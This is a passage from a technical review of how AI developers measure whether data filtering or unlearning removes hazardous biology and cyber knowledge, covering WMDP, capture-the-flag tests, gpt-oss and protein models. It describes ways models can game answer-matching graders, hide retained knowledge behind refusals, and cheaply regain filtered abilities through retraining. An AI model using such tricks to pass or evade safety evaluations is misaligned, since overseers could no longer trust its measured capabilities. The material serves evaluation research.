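One grader in Feng and colleagues' study had average errors of 0.071 on wrong answers and 0.161 on correct ones, which can serve as f and m. If an unfiltered twin answered 60% of questions correctly and a filtered model 5%, their measured scores would be about 53% and 11%. The filter would have removed 92% of the correct answers, but the measured reduction would be 79%. Most of this distortion comes from wrong answers that the grader accepts, because the filtered model gives so many wrong answers.

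The remedy is to have an expert mark a sample of the same answers, estimate both error rates and solve for the true share:

c = (s − f)/(1 − f − m)

The sample must include answers from both twins because f may differ between them. A grader is more likely to mistakenly accept a fluent false answer that uses the right vocabulary than one that just repeats a token, so two models that know equally little can get different scores.

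### Refusals, broken output and long answers

A refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model retains the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Gu and colleagues found that IDK+AP made models decline many WMDP biology questions while their multiple-choice accuracy on those questions stayed high, so the method had mostly trained the models to withhold knowledge they still had. Refusals can also be unstable. When the researchers applied RMU and then trained the model to reply "I don't know", it declined 63% of questions the first time they were asked, but only 26% both the first time and when asked again.

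Developers should therefore count refusals separately and compare the written score with multiple-choice accuracy. For a filtered model, it is simpler to run the written test before any refusal training, because the released model's score would reflect both missing knowledge and refusals.

Broken output causes the opposite mistake, since a model that can no longer write looks safe on a written hazard test. If only a low score matters, the NPO model's 0.02 was better than RMU's 0.16. Adding written answers to a hazard test can therefore favour the more damaged model. The developer also needs written tests on harmless subjects, like the mathematics problems that exposed NPO's damage to Qwen, and someone should read a sample of the hazardous answers. RMU and NPO fail differently. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a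 description and the NPO model repeated tokens.

When a fifth option, "I don't know", is added to the multiple-choice test, unlearned models can choose it because it comes last rather than because of what it says. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added this option, and an NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time. Gu and colleagues replaced its text with a remark about liking the weather in California, and models unlearned by NPO and similar methods still chose it at similarly high rates. When they put the fifth option in random positions, NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark about the weather 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

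A model could also get credit for a long answer by listing several possibilities, one of which is right. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had two models pad their answers, offer several candidates when unsure, or follow the right answer with a contradictory one. These tricks almost always lowered the scores. The exception involved Gemma-2-2B, a small grader that accepted every answer in some groups of questions. Graders that had to mark answers right or wrong were also harder to fool than those that could give partial credit.

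So verbosity is a minor problem with a capable grader and a clear reference answer, though it can still make grades noisy. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes long answers and approximate numbers that led the same grader to different verdicts on repeated attempts. Asking for one short answer and stating in advance how close a number must be removes much of this noise.

A written test can also miss knowledge because the model gets only one attempt at one wording. Singh and colleagues rephrased each question up to 15 times, added unrelated questions and answers to some prompts, and treated a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. Measured accuracy rose by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% after unlearning. This is a sensible test of whether determined users could extract an answer, but repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. A model with a 2% chance of guessing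 correctly on each try has a 92% chance of at least one correct guess in 128 independent tries.

### How much carries over to filtering

Broken output should be a smaller problem for filtering. NPO repeatedly lowers the probability of particular text in a trained model, which can damage the model's ability to write as well as its knowledge. Filtering involves no such step, and Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could still handle general requests. A near-zero written score is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge in a filtered model than in one that has undergone NPO, if the filtered model still writes well on neighbouring subjects.

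Reisizadeh and colleagues have more direct evidence of how a model answers when it hasn't learned the facts. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Training one small model with these facts and another without them takes little compute, and the second resembles a filtered model. When each model sampled one answer per question, the entailment score was 0.288 with the facts and 0.169 without them. The model without the facts still wrote fluently, but when asked about the subject of one author's books, it named psychology instead of leadership.

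A model that has never seen the facts can thus score well above zero by guessing plausibly. One unlearning method in the study lowered the score to 0.001, far below that of the model trained without the facts, which suggests that the method had taught the model to avoid the answers. With 128 attempts per question, the score of the model trained without the facts rose to 0.622. In another test, based on news articles, a model trained without the relevant article had to name the bus route that replaced route 666 to Hel in Poland. At least one of its 64 answers gave the correct number, 669.

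This floor won't be the same size on WMDP, because technical details in biology are harder to guess than an author's field. But the experiment shows that a few correct written answers from a filtered model may be lucky guesses, so they don't prove that the filter missed something.

Filtered models with equal choice scores can also write very different answers, though for another reason. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the difference came largely from the damage unlearning did to writing. Between two filtered models, it would more likely come from knowledge that is hidden by guessing when scores are near 25%, as it did with medicine. The NPO and RMU figures therefore support adding a written test to a filtering study, but don't indicate how large a gap to expect.

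A model must be trained for conversation before such a test, and this training needs the same care as practice with multiple-choice questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations teach a model the information they are supposed to test for.

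## WMDP-Cyber: questions that test more than the filtered text

More than half of WMDP's questions are about cybersecurity, but the best evidence on filtering hazardous text, from EleutherAI, concerns biology. A developer who filtered out text about computer attacks would probably use the cyber questions to check the result. That check works only if the answers depend on the text that the filter removes, and many of them probably don't.

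### Searching the documents for the answers

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) came across this problem in *SHRED*, while testing an unlearning method of the same name. The method makes a model less likely to produce the least predictable words in a set of documents, such as names, dates and technical terms, so it can remove only what the documents contain. When the researchers applied it to the cybersecurity documents that come with WMDP, Zephyr-7B lost only about three to five points on the cyber questions.

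To find out why, they took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, dropped common ones, and searched for the rest in the matching document collection. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

Many of the cyber matches were accidental. Hu and colleagues inspected five, and in four of them the document had nothing to do with the question. In one, the search matched "special", from the answer to a question about how Windows stores passwords, to "specially" in a document about graphics memory on phones. In another, "downloads" matched part of a web address. The one real match involved a command for a hacking tool, but the document contained only the command's general pattern, not the answer.

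From this, the researchers estimate that the collection teaches 10 to 15% of the cyber questions. The arithmetic is slightly off, since a fifth of 46.1% is 9.2%. A bigger problem is that they checked only five matches and didn't choose them at random. Even in a random sample of five, one real match would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, so the collection could teach anywhere from almost none of the questions to a third of them. The researchers took the first five matches in the order of the test, and these fell within the first six questions, although fewer than half of all questions have a match. The beginning of the test may therefore not be typical.

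Hu and colleagues treat 46.1% as an upper limit, but a keyword search also misses real overlap, because a document can explain an answer in different words. The search also ignored words of fewer than seven characters, and many computing terms are that short. An answer consisting of a short command or a number would count as unmatched even if a document explained it in full.

SHRED's result provides a rough check on the estimate. Zephyr-7B scores 44.0% on the cyber questions, so by the guessing formula it can answer about a quarter of them without guessing. If the collection covers 10 to 15% of the questions and SHRED removed all of the model's knowledge of their answers, accuracy would fall by two to three points. The observed fall of three to five points is a little larger. The estimate is not unreasonable, but this check can't confirm it because SHRED may have missed some facts and damaged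 some unrelated ones.

The difference between the two subjects is more reliable than the estimate, because accidental matches should raise both percentages. Nobody inspected the biology matches, though, and longer words in biology answers may explain part of the gap. But the way Li and colleagues assembled the collections is an independent reason to expect a gap. The biology collection includes the papers they used to write the biology questions, whereas they did not write the cybersecurity questions from the passages in the cybersecurity collection. They found those passages by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for phrases such as "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". They kept only the passages that a language model rated at least nine out of ten for detailed instructions on attacks.

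The test may therefore make a biology filter built from its collection look better than it is, but it could make a cyber filter built the same way look worse, because the cyber documents are much less related to the questions.

### Questions that no document answers

Some cyber questions would remain answerable even if a filter removed every text about attacks. One of the five that Hu and colleagues inspected requires working out the output of a short program. A simpler program might start with the number 3, double it four times, subtract 5 and print the result, 43. Anyone who can read the code can work out that answer, even if no document contains it.

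The password question is different, since a model can't deduce from the question alone how Windows stores passwords. But the rule is ordinary knowledge for Windows administrators. It appears in manuals and training courses that a filter should leave in place, because administrators need them to keep accounts secure.

The test's categories are a better guide than five examples to how common the reading questions are. Three categories require the model to interpret low-level machine instructions, program functions or recorded network traffic. Li and colleagues count 881 questions in these categories, or 44% of the cyber test. Some of these questions also require specialist facts, such as the layout of a network message, so fewer than 44% test reasoning alone. Another 271 questions test background knowledge.

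More recent question sets depend even more on reasoning. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes *CTI-Reasoning*, a test of 200 multiple-choice questions about software weaknesses and attack patterns, and classifies 96% of them as requiring analysis rather than memory. This makes the test useful for measuring whether a model can reason about security, but poor at detecting whether documents were removed from its training data.

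### Two errors in opposite directions

A cyber score can therefore stay high even when a filter has worked perfectly. It can also fall when the filter has removed nothing dangerous, if the model has become worse at reading code. An invented example shows both errors, with 44% of the questions needing only reading and the other 56% needing facts about attacks.

| Model | Reading questions | Fact questions | Whole test |
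|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 90% | 70% | 79% |
| Filter that removes every fact about attacks | 90% | 25% | 54% |
| Filter that only damages coding ability | 60% | 70% | 66% |

The model still scores 54% after the perfect filter. Measured by above-chance accuracy, the perfect filter appears to have removed only 47% of the hazardous knowledge, although it actually removed all of it. The useless filter appears to have removed a quarter.

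The second error is a real possibility because much of the text about attacks contains code. A filter that removed this text would also remove programming examples, including some of the best material on how programs fail.

Unlearning results show that general damage to a model can lower its WMDP-Cyber score. When Li and colleagues applied a method called SSD to Zephyr-7B, its cyber score fell from 44.0% to 35.0%. Its score on MMLU's college computer science questions also fell, from 50% to 35%, and its overall MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 40.7%. Because the model got worse across MMLU as well, its lower cyber score is not evidence that SSD precisely removed hazardous knowledge.

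RMU lowered the same model's cyber score to 28.2% and left college computer science almost unchanged at 49%, but the score on MMLU's introductory computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%. Hu and colleagues argue that RMU lowers the cyber score much more than SHRED does because it disrupts a model's reasoning across the whole domain, including on questions the documents don't cover. The drop on introductory questions fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

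A developer could separate these effects with little extra work by scoring the reading categories and the factual ones separately, and by giving the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model some code-reading questions unrelated to security. If the filtered model does equally well on the unrelated code but worse on the factual security questions, the filter has probably removed knowledge about security. Testing whether the filter has made the model less able to carry out attacks requires an open-ended task.

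### Nova Premier: more knowledge, no more captured flags

The usual tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which security specialists have long used for training and competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, file or website. A player who finds and exploits the flaw can read the flag, which is practically impossible to guess, and software checks the player's answer.

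*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) compared Amazon's new model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on a combined set of public cybersecurity questions, but its solve rate on forty capture-the-flag challenges did not improve correspondingly. The researchers concluded that greater knowledge had not made the model better at carrying out attacks.

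That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. With forty challenges, each success is worth 2.5 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate improvement. Only challenges solved in a single response counted, while an attacker would try again. The model also had its safeguards on. In one challenge, it worked out how to exploit a program that loads files unsafely, but a content filter stopped it before it had written the attack. In another, it described how to rebuild a damaged encryption key but didn't do the calculation. Krishna and colleagues attribute several such failures to safety training rather than a lack of skill. If they are right, the scores partly reflect the model's safeguards.

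The same evaluation shows the opposite pattern in biology. Nova Premier beat Nova Pro by only two points on WMDP's biology questions, but by 14 points on finding the fix for a faulty laboratory protocol (48% against 34%) and by 13 points on a written version of that task (23% against 10%). A change in a knowledge score can therefore either understate or overstate a change in practical ability.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a similar gap between parts of a task and the whole. Grok 4 had much more cyber knowledge and skill at exploiting flaws than earlier models, but outside testers found that it was still worse than a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

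### How developers test cyber ability in 2026

Many of the tests from that period have since become too easy for models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard capture-the-flag set, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. In another test, CyberGym, a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 drops CyberGym because the best models score near the maximum.

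The tests that replaced them involve real software and longer attacks. In one, Claude Opus 5 looked for flaws in fully updated open-source programs without hints. In another, it received crashes from Firefox 147 and had to turn them into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so blocked output could not be mistaken for inability, as it could in Amazon's results.

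| Model | Open-source programs: found a flaw | Open-source programs: complete exploits | Firefox: at least partial progress | Firefox: working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% of targets | 0 | 68.8% of trials | 8.8% of trials |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

Claude Opus 5 is almost as good as Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. A single figure for "cyber ability" or a multiple-choice score would hide this difference. Anthropic has run the same tests on its newer Mythos 5.1, which does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of them.

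Simulated networks come closer still to a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 5 a starting point inside a simulated company network, and the model completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. On a network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23. However, there were no human defenders to act on the alarms. Epoch AI reports that the institute found that both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take human experts several working days.

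Some models have found previously unknown flaws in real products during a test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol found several while attempting challenges from the FrontierCyber benchmark. This is strong evidence of ability because no answer existed for the model to memorise.

Question sets now have a smaller role in cybersecurity than in biology and chemistry. The table of contents of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card lists two practical benchmarks under cyber capabilities and WMDP under biology and chemistry. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for those two subjects, 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the chemistry questions. Meta, however, still reports scores on the cyber questions.

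One reason for the split is that a computer can safely run a cyberattack in a sealed environment and check the result. Testing whether a model helps someone grow a virus takes a laboratory, trained staff and months of work, so questions remain the practical option in biology for most developers.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare a model trained on data filtered for cyber content with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data on tasks such as these. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering for abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking, among the field's open questions.

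Anthropic has come closest to attempting this in a commercial model. While training Claude Opus 4.7, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to ITPro. Anthropic doesn't specify in the quoted statement whether the efforts included a data filter. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi describes the model as more capable than Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cyber ability. Successful efforts would produce this result, but cyber ability might have stayed level without them. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened, because they have no otherwise identical model trained without the efforts to compare.

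Finding the text to remove should not be the main obstacle. *RedSage* (2026) describes a classifier that picks cybersecurity text out of a large web collection. The developers used the text to train a security assistant, but a filter could use the same kind of classifier to remove it. Their dataset of about 46.8 billion tokens evidently contains enough material for an experiment, even though it includes some general text they added to preserve the model's other knowledge.

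The greater difficulty is that models as small as EleutherAI's would probably fail every attack in the table above. The filtered and unfiltered models would then both score zero, which is another floor effect. A useful experiment needs either much stronger models, which would cost much more, or easier tasks with partial credit.

ExploitBench shows how much partial credit can help. It takes 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and divides the path from a first crash to full control into 16 milestones that software can check. In roughly 400 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits and Claude Opus 4.8 produced two, a difference too small to mean much. But when prompted to keep trying, Sonnet 5 reached an average of 4.18 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. NIST, an American government agency, already reports these milestones for Kimi K3, a Chinese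 model whose weights anyone can download. A filtering study for smaller models would need a similar scale that starts with much simpler steps.

### Whether attack and defence can be separated

Many people doubt that such a filter is worth building, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it. Li and colleagues give the example of software that detects unusual activity on a network, which helps power grid operators notice an intruder but also helps an intruder work out how to look normal. They think most cybersecurity knowledge has both uses, so they consider their biology questions the more promising guide to removing knowledge, though they recommend both the biology and cybersecurity questions for measuring it.

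A filter might also fail to prevent attacks even if its developer accepted the harm to defenders, because a model that is very good at programming may be able to work out an attack from the code in front of it. Claude Opus 5 gives this argument some support, since Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill to general improvement. But the system card describes no filter for cyber text, so its pretraining data presumably included a lot of text about attacks. Its results show that a model can do these tasks without being deliberately trained on them, but not that it could do them without having seen that text.

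The usual reply is that the knowledge needed for attack and defence overlaps more in some areas than in others. WMDP has 454 questions on exploiting a flaw and on what an attacker does afterwards, including how to use well-known attack tools. Professional testers need that knowledge, but most programmers can write secure code without it. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also suggests that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate abilities. If exploiting flaws depends more on specialist text, a filter could reduce that ability and leave most of the ability to find and repair them, but someone would have to train the models to test this.

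The unlearning results do not settle whether the overlap is worse in cybersecurity than elsewhere. RMU removed half of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on introductory computer security, which looks like good evidence of entanglement, but it removed almost all of the model's above-chance accuracy on ordinary virology, where the score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

Developers can also give different people different models. Li and colleagues proposed giving the public the restricted model and approved security professionals the full one. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announces a similar arrangement, with a cybersecurity model and two levels of access for approved defenders. Anthropic instead restricts some uses according to the request. Anyone may ask Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, which programmers do to improve their own software, but its safeguards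 block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it.

Making several versions of a model with data filtering is expensive because each version needs its own pretraining run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tries to avoid this by confining what a model learns from each sensitive subject to parameters that the developer can later remove, so one training run yields several versions. In a configuration that keeps virology, the method came close to the performance of data filtering at several model sizes.

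None of these arrangements help with an open-weight model that includes the knowledge, because everyone who downloads it gets the same weights. Its developer has to make one choice about whether to filter, for both attackers and defenders. To choose well, the developer would need to know how much a filter reduces the model's success at exploiting flaws and how much it reduces its success at finding and repairing them.

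## Filters judged on tasks: gpt-oss and protein models

The missing cyber experiment would need both a demanding task and an unfiltered twin. Researchers in biology have done each separately. OpenAI tested a filtered language model on laboratory troubleshooting and long written answers, but published no scores for an unfiltered twin. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained filtered and unfiltered twins at five sizes, but these are protein models, which can't read or write English.

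### What OpenAI disclosed about its filter

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) briefly describes how the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data by reusing GPT-4o's filters for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

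OpenAI doesn't state in either document how much text the filter removed or how often it made mistakes. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, said in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that AI companies avoid revealing such details because of competition and copyright risks.

### Five biology tests

OpenAI ran its biology tests to decide whether it could safely release the model. Its threshold for concern, which it calls High capability, is reached when a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that it had deliberately made more dangerous. It rewarded this version for complying with unsafe requests, gave it extra practice at browsing the web, and trained it on biology data that included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions. A WMDP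 score for this version would therefore have shown little except how well it had learned those questions.

| Test | Form of answer | Expert score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Written, graded by a model with a rubric | about 20% | Released gpt-oss near 0%, retrained version above the experts |
| ProtocolQA | Short written answer | 54% | All below |
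| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% | All below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 40% (average) | All above |

Two of the five tests are still multiple-choice, but the open-ended ones require much more than WMDP does. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI removed the options from 108 questions, so the model has to propose its own fix for each faulty protocol. Memorised text helps less on TroubleshootingBench, because its 52 protocols are not online. Scientists wrote them down from their own work, then introduced realistic mistakes of the kind people learn to notice by working in a laboratory.

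The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and improved its browsing and biology, it did better than the experts, so the score of zero was not evidence that the filter had worked.

ProtocolQA carried particular weight in OpenAI's decision. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, explains that OpenAI's stronger o3 model had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds in advance, but didn't share them. It is also unclear what the human score of 54% represents. The model card describes it as the experts' consensus score, but Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile of individual experts.

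These comparisons with experts have also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge.

### Why these scores can't isolate the filter

Without an otherwise identical unfiltered model, like the one EleutherAI trained, a wrong answer on ProtocolQA could equally be due to the filter, the model's size or weak reasoning about experiments. OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with three open models from other companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. On most of the tests, at least one of them scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison is a sensible way to find out whether a release would give attackers something new, but it provides almost no information about the filter because the models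 differ in size, training and data. For example, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench, but that doesn't mean filtering improved its performance.

As with WMDP-Cyber, a good filter might not affect the scores on most of these tests. ProtocolQA uses common published procedures that biologists follow every day. A filter for weapons text should leave those in the training data, so even a perfect filter might not lower the score. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker would get stuck. Such tests are reasonable for estimating how much a model could help, since an attacker also needs ordinary laboratory skills, but their scores are a poor check on which documents are missing from the training data. The web browser makes them an even poorer check, because the model can look up some of what it never learned.

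Sample size would be a problem even with a twin. Wallace and colleagues compared models and experts on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, one for each protocol. At a score of 36%, the standard error is nearly 7 points. If the twins' errors were independent, their scores would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Asking both twins the same questions reduces this figure somewhat, but the test could still easily miss a moderate effect from filtering.

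#### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model that matches gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics, is the nearest thing to a control. OpenAI had not halved its biology data, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals and found that gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect.

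This is weak evidence about the halving, since two models with different training histories can score similarly on general tests for different reasons. It is even weaker evidence about the weapons filter, because Wallace and colleagues don't state whether o4-mini's data went through the same filter. If it did, both models lack the same documents, and comparing them can't show the filter's effect.

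Halving is also much milder than filtering. If a fact appears in 200 documents and a model needs about 50 to learn it, as in the earlier example, halving leaves more than enough. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text. Their comparison supports this somewhat for ordinary biology, but hardly at all for the documents that the filter removed.

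They mention a better experiment among the study's limitations, which is to train the finished model on the removed documents. OpenAI could train one copy of gpt-oss on those documents and another on the same amount of harmless biology, then test both. The first copy would not be equivalent to a model pretrained without the filter, because a model may learn less from text it sees only at the end. But a large gap between the copies' results would show that the filter had removed useful information, and the experiment would not require a second pretraining run.

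### What protein models predict

Proteins are chains of amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so they can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. During training, the software hides some of the letters, and the model predicts them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to learn regularities in how proteins work, for instance that a certain position in a family of proteins almost always holds the same amino acid.

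Protein language models help researchers design drugs and enzymes, but they could also help someone alter a virus, so some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on 23 models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones for the same number of steps. The narrowest filter removed proteins from the families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the sequences. A broader one removed all viral proteins (0.9%), and the broadest also removed similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%).

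The researchers used three tests, none of them multiple-choice. The simplest measures the model's loss when it predicts amino acids hidden one at a time in sequences it has not seen.

Another test is whether the model can predict which mutations damage a protein. For a change at one position, its score is

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.30 and the new one 0.03, the score is −2.30. Another replacement with a probability of 0.20 scores −0.41, so the model in effect predicts that it does less harm. The researchers rank all the mutations by this score and compare the ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

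The last test concerns how proteins fold, which can bring amino acids far apart in the chain into contact. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict these contacts from the model's internal activity, using pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein of 200 amino acids, they took the 200 pairs with the highest predicted probability and counted how many actually touch.

### Losses on viral and other proteins

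The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the scores on viral proteins, compared with the unfiltered twin.

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in mutation correlation | Change in correct long-range contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

At 3 billion parameters, the rise in loss means the typical probability of the right amino acid fell by about 16% (e^(−0.173) = 0.84). With the broadest filter, it fell by about 23%. On proteins from other organisms, the loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and the mutation correlation stayed within 0.009. Contact prediction for those proteins improved by 0.6 points in the largest model. The filter is selective, although its effect on viral proteins is moderate.

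Some tests detect the filter's effect in smaller models than others do. The increase in loss on viral proteins was significant even at 8 million parameters, though it was only 0.006. Contact prediction got clearly worse at 150 million parameters and above, while the fall in mutation correlation was significant only at 650 million and above. A developer who tested only mutation prediction in a small model could have concluded that the filter did nothing.

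The effect grows because unfiltered models learn more about viruses as they get larger, while filtered ones learn much less. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the two gains were almost identical. This agrees with what Rathi and Radford found when they filtered out medical data for a very different kind of model. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

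#### An average that hides the viruses

In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 78% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. Their mutation correlation fell by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for the influenza family, so the average drop of 0.124 is a poor guide to the filter's effect on influenza.

The unfiltered models also happened to predict retroviruses best, and across viral families, filtering reduced the larger models' performance most where their unfiltered versions did best. As in Anthropic's experiment, there was little knowledge for filtering to remove where the unfiltered model had learned little. An unchanged score for influenza is therefore no evidence that filtering would fail in a model that had learned more about influenza.

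### Restoring the ability for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then trained each filtered model on the removed viral sequences until it matched its unfiltered version. The most expensive case was restoring sequence prediction in the largest model, which took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. That costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring mutation prediction took less computation and cost roughly $16 to $23 at the same rate. The estimated cost of undoing a filter depends on the test that defines success, as it did in *DETER*.

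The price excludes finding and preparing the sequences, but this omission is small for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. The training also slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 at 650 million parameters. Although performance recovered on average, scores on some individual mutation tests remained below the unfiltered model's level after the full 5,000 steps, by up to 0.136.

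A further experiment separates missing knowledge from lack of practice at the task. The researchers gave the largest filtered and unfiltered models laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. On held-out viral mutations, the filtered model's correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, but the unfiltered model also improved, so the gap between them shrank by only about a fifth, from about 0.116 to 0.091. The filtered model's gain equals 63% of the original gap, so without retesting the unfiltered model, the researchers could easily have mistaken general improvement at the task for the return of filtered knowledge.

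### Evo 2: what the outputs did not show

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out of its training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses badly, which its developers took as a sign that it had learned little about them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined the seven-billion-parameter version using BioRiskEval, the paper's set of tests for such models.

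They first scored the model by the usual method, using the probability it gave to each mutated sequence. These scores had an average correlation with laboratory measurements of 0.034, close to zero. They then trained a linear probe to predict the measurements from the model's internal activity, using 400 measured mutations from each of 14 experiments. On about 148,500 other mutations, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159. The two correlations were computed on slightly different data, but the usual method also did poorly on the mutations used to test the probe. The probe did about as well as the usual method does with a protein model trained without filtering.

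Part of that increase comes from the probe's training, which included thousands of laboratory results on viral mutations. Wei and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model with no training on DNA sequences. They report that Evo 2's result was 52.8% better than Llama's best, which puts Llama at about 0.104. So a probe could reach about two thirds of Evo 2's result using a model that wasn't trained on genomes. The remaining 0.055 is better evidence of what Evo 2 learned in training, perhaps from the genomes that were left in its data.

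The results of further training support the idea that the model had more information than it used. After 2,000 steps on viral sequences, the ordinary score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, but the probe's score hardly changed. It's plausible that training mainly taught the model to use information in its predictions that its internal activity already contained. Alternatively, a linear probe may be unable to score much above 0.16 on any version of this model, in which case it would have missed newly learned information.

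These abilities are very limited. A correlation of 0.159 accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the ranking. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call the model's predictions too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised.

#### Consequences for scores based on outputs

Lettered answers, cloze scores, written answers and completed tasks all depend on a model's output, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the information or that it has the information and doesn't use it. This problem is familiar from small models that struggle with lettered options, and Evo 2 suggests that it can remain even when the score is a probability.

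This matters most for open-weight models, because a user needs the weights to read the model's internal activity. Even then, a probe usually yields a number or a category, which might help rank mutations but could not produce a laboratory protocol. For a language model, the bigger worry is that hidden information could make retraining quicker.

A probe's score is also hard to interpret without an unfiltered twin for comparison. Llama's result shows that a probe can learn from its labelled examples, and Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to show how the probe would have scored without filtering. The contact test in the protein study avoids both problems. Its classifier learned from 20 non-viral proteins, so it could not pick up facts about viruses from them, and the researchers used it on both the filtered and unfiltered models. The filtered model did worse on viral proteins, which is good evidence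 that filtering reduced the information inside the model as well as changing its outputs.

### Realism or a control

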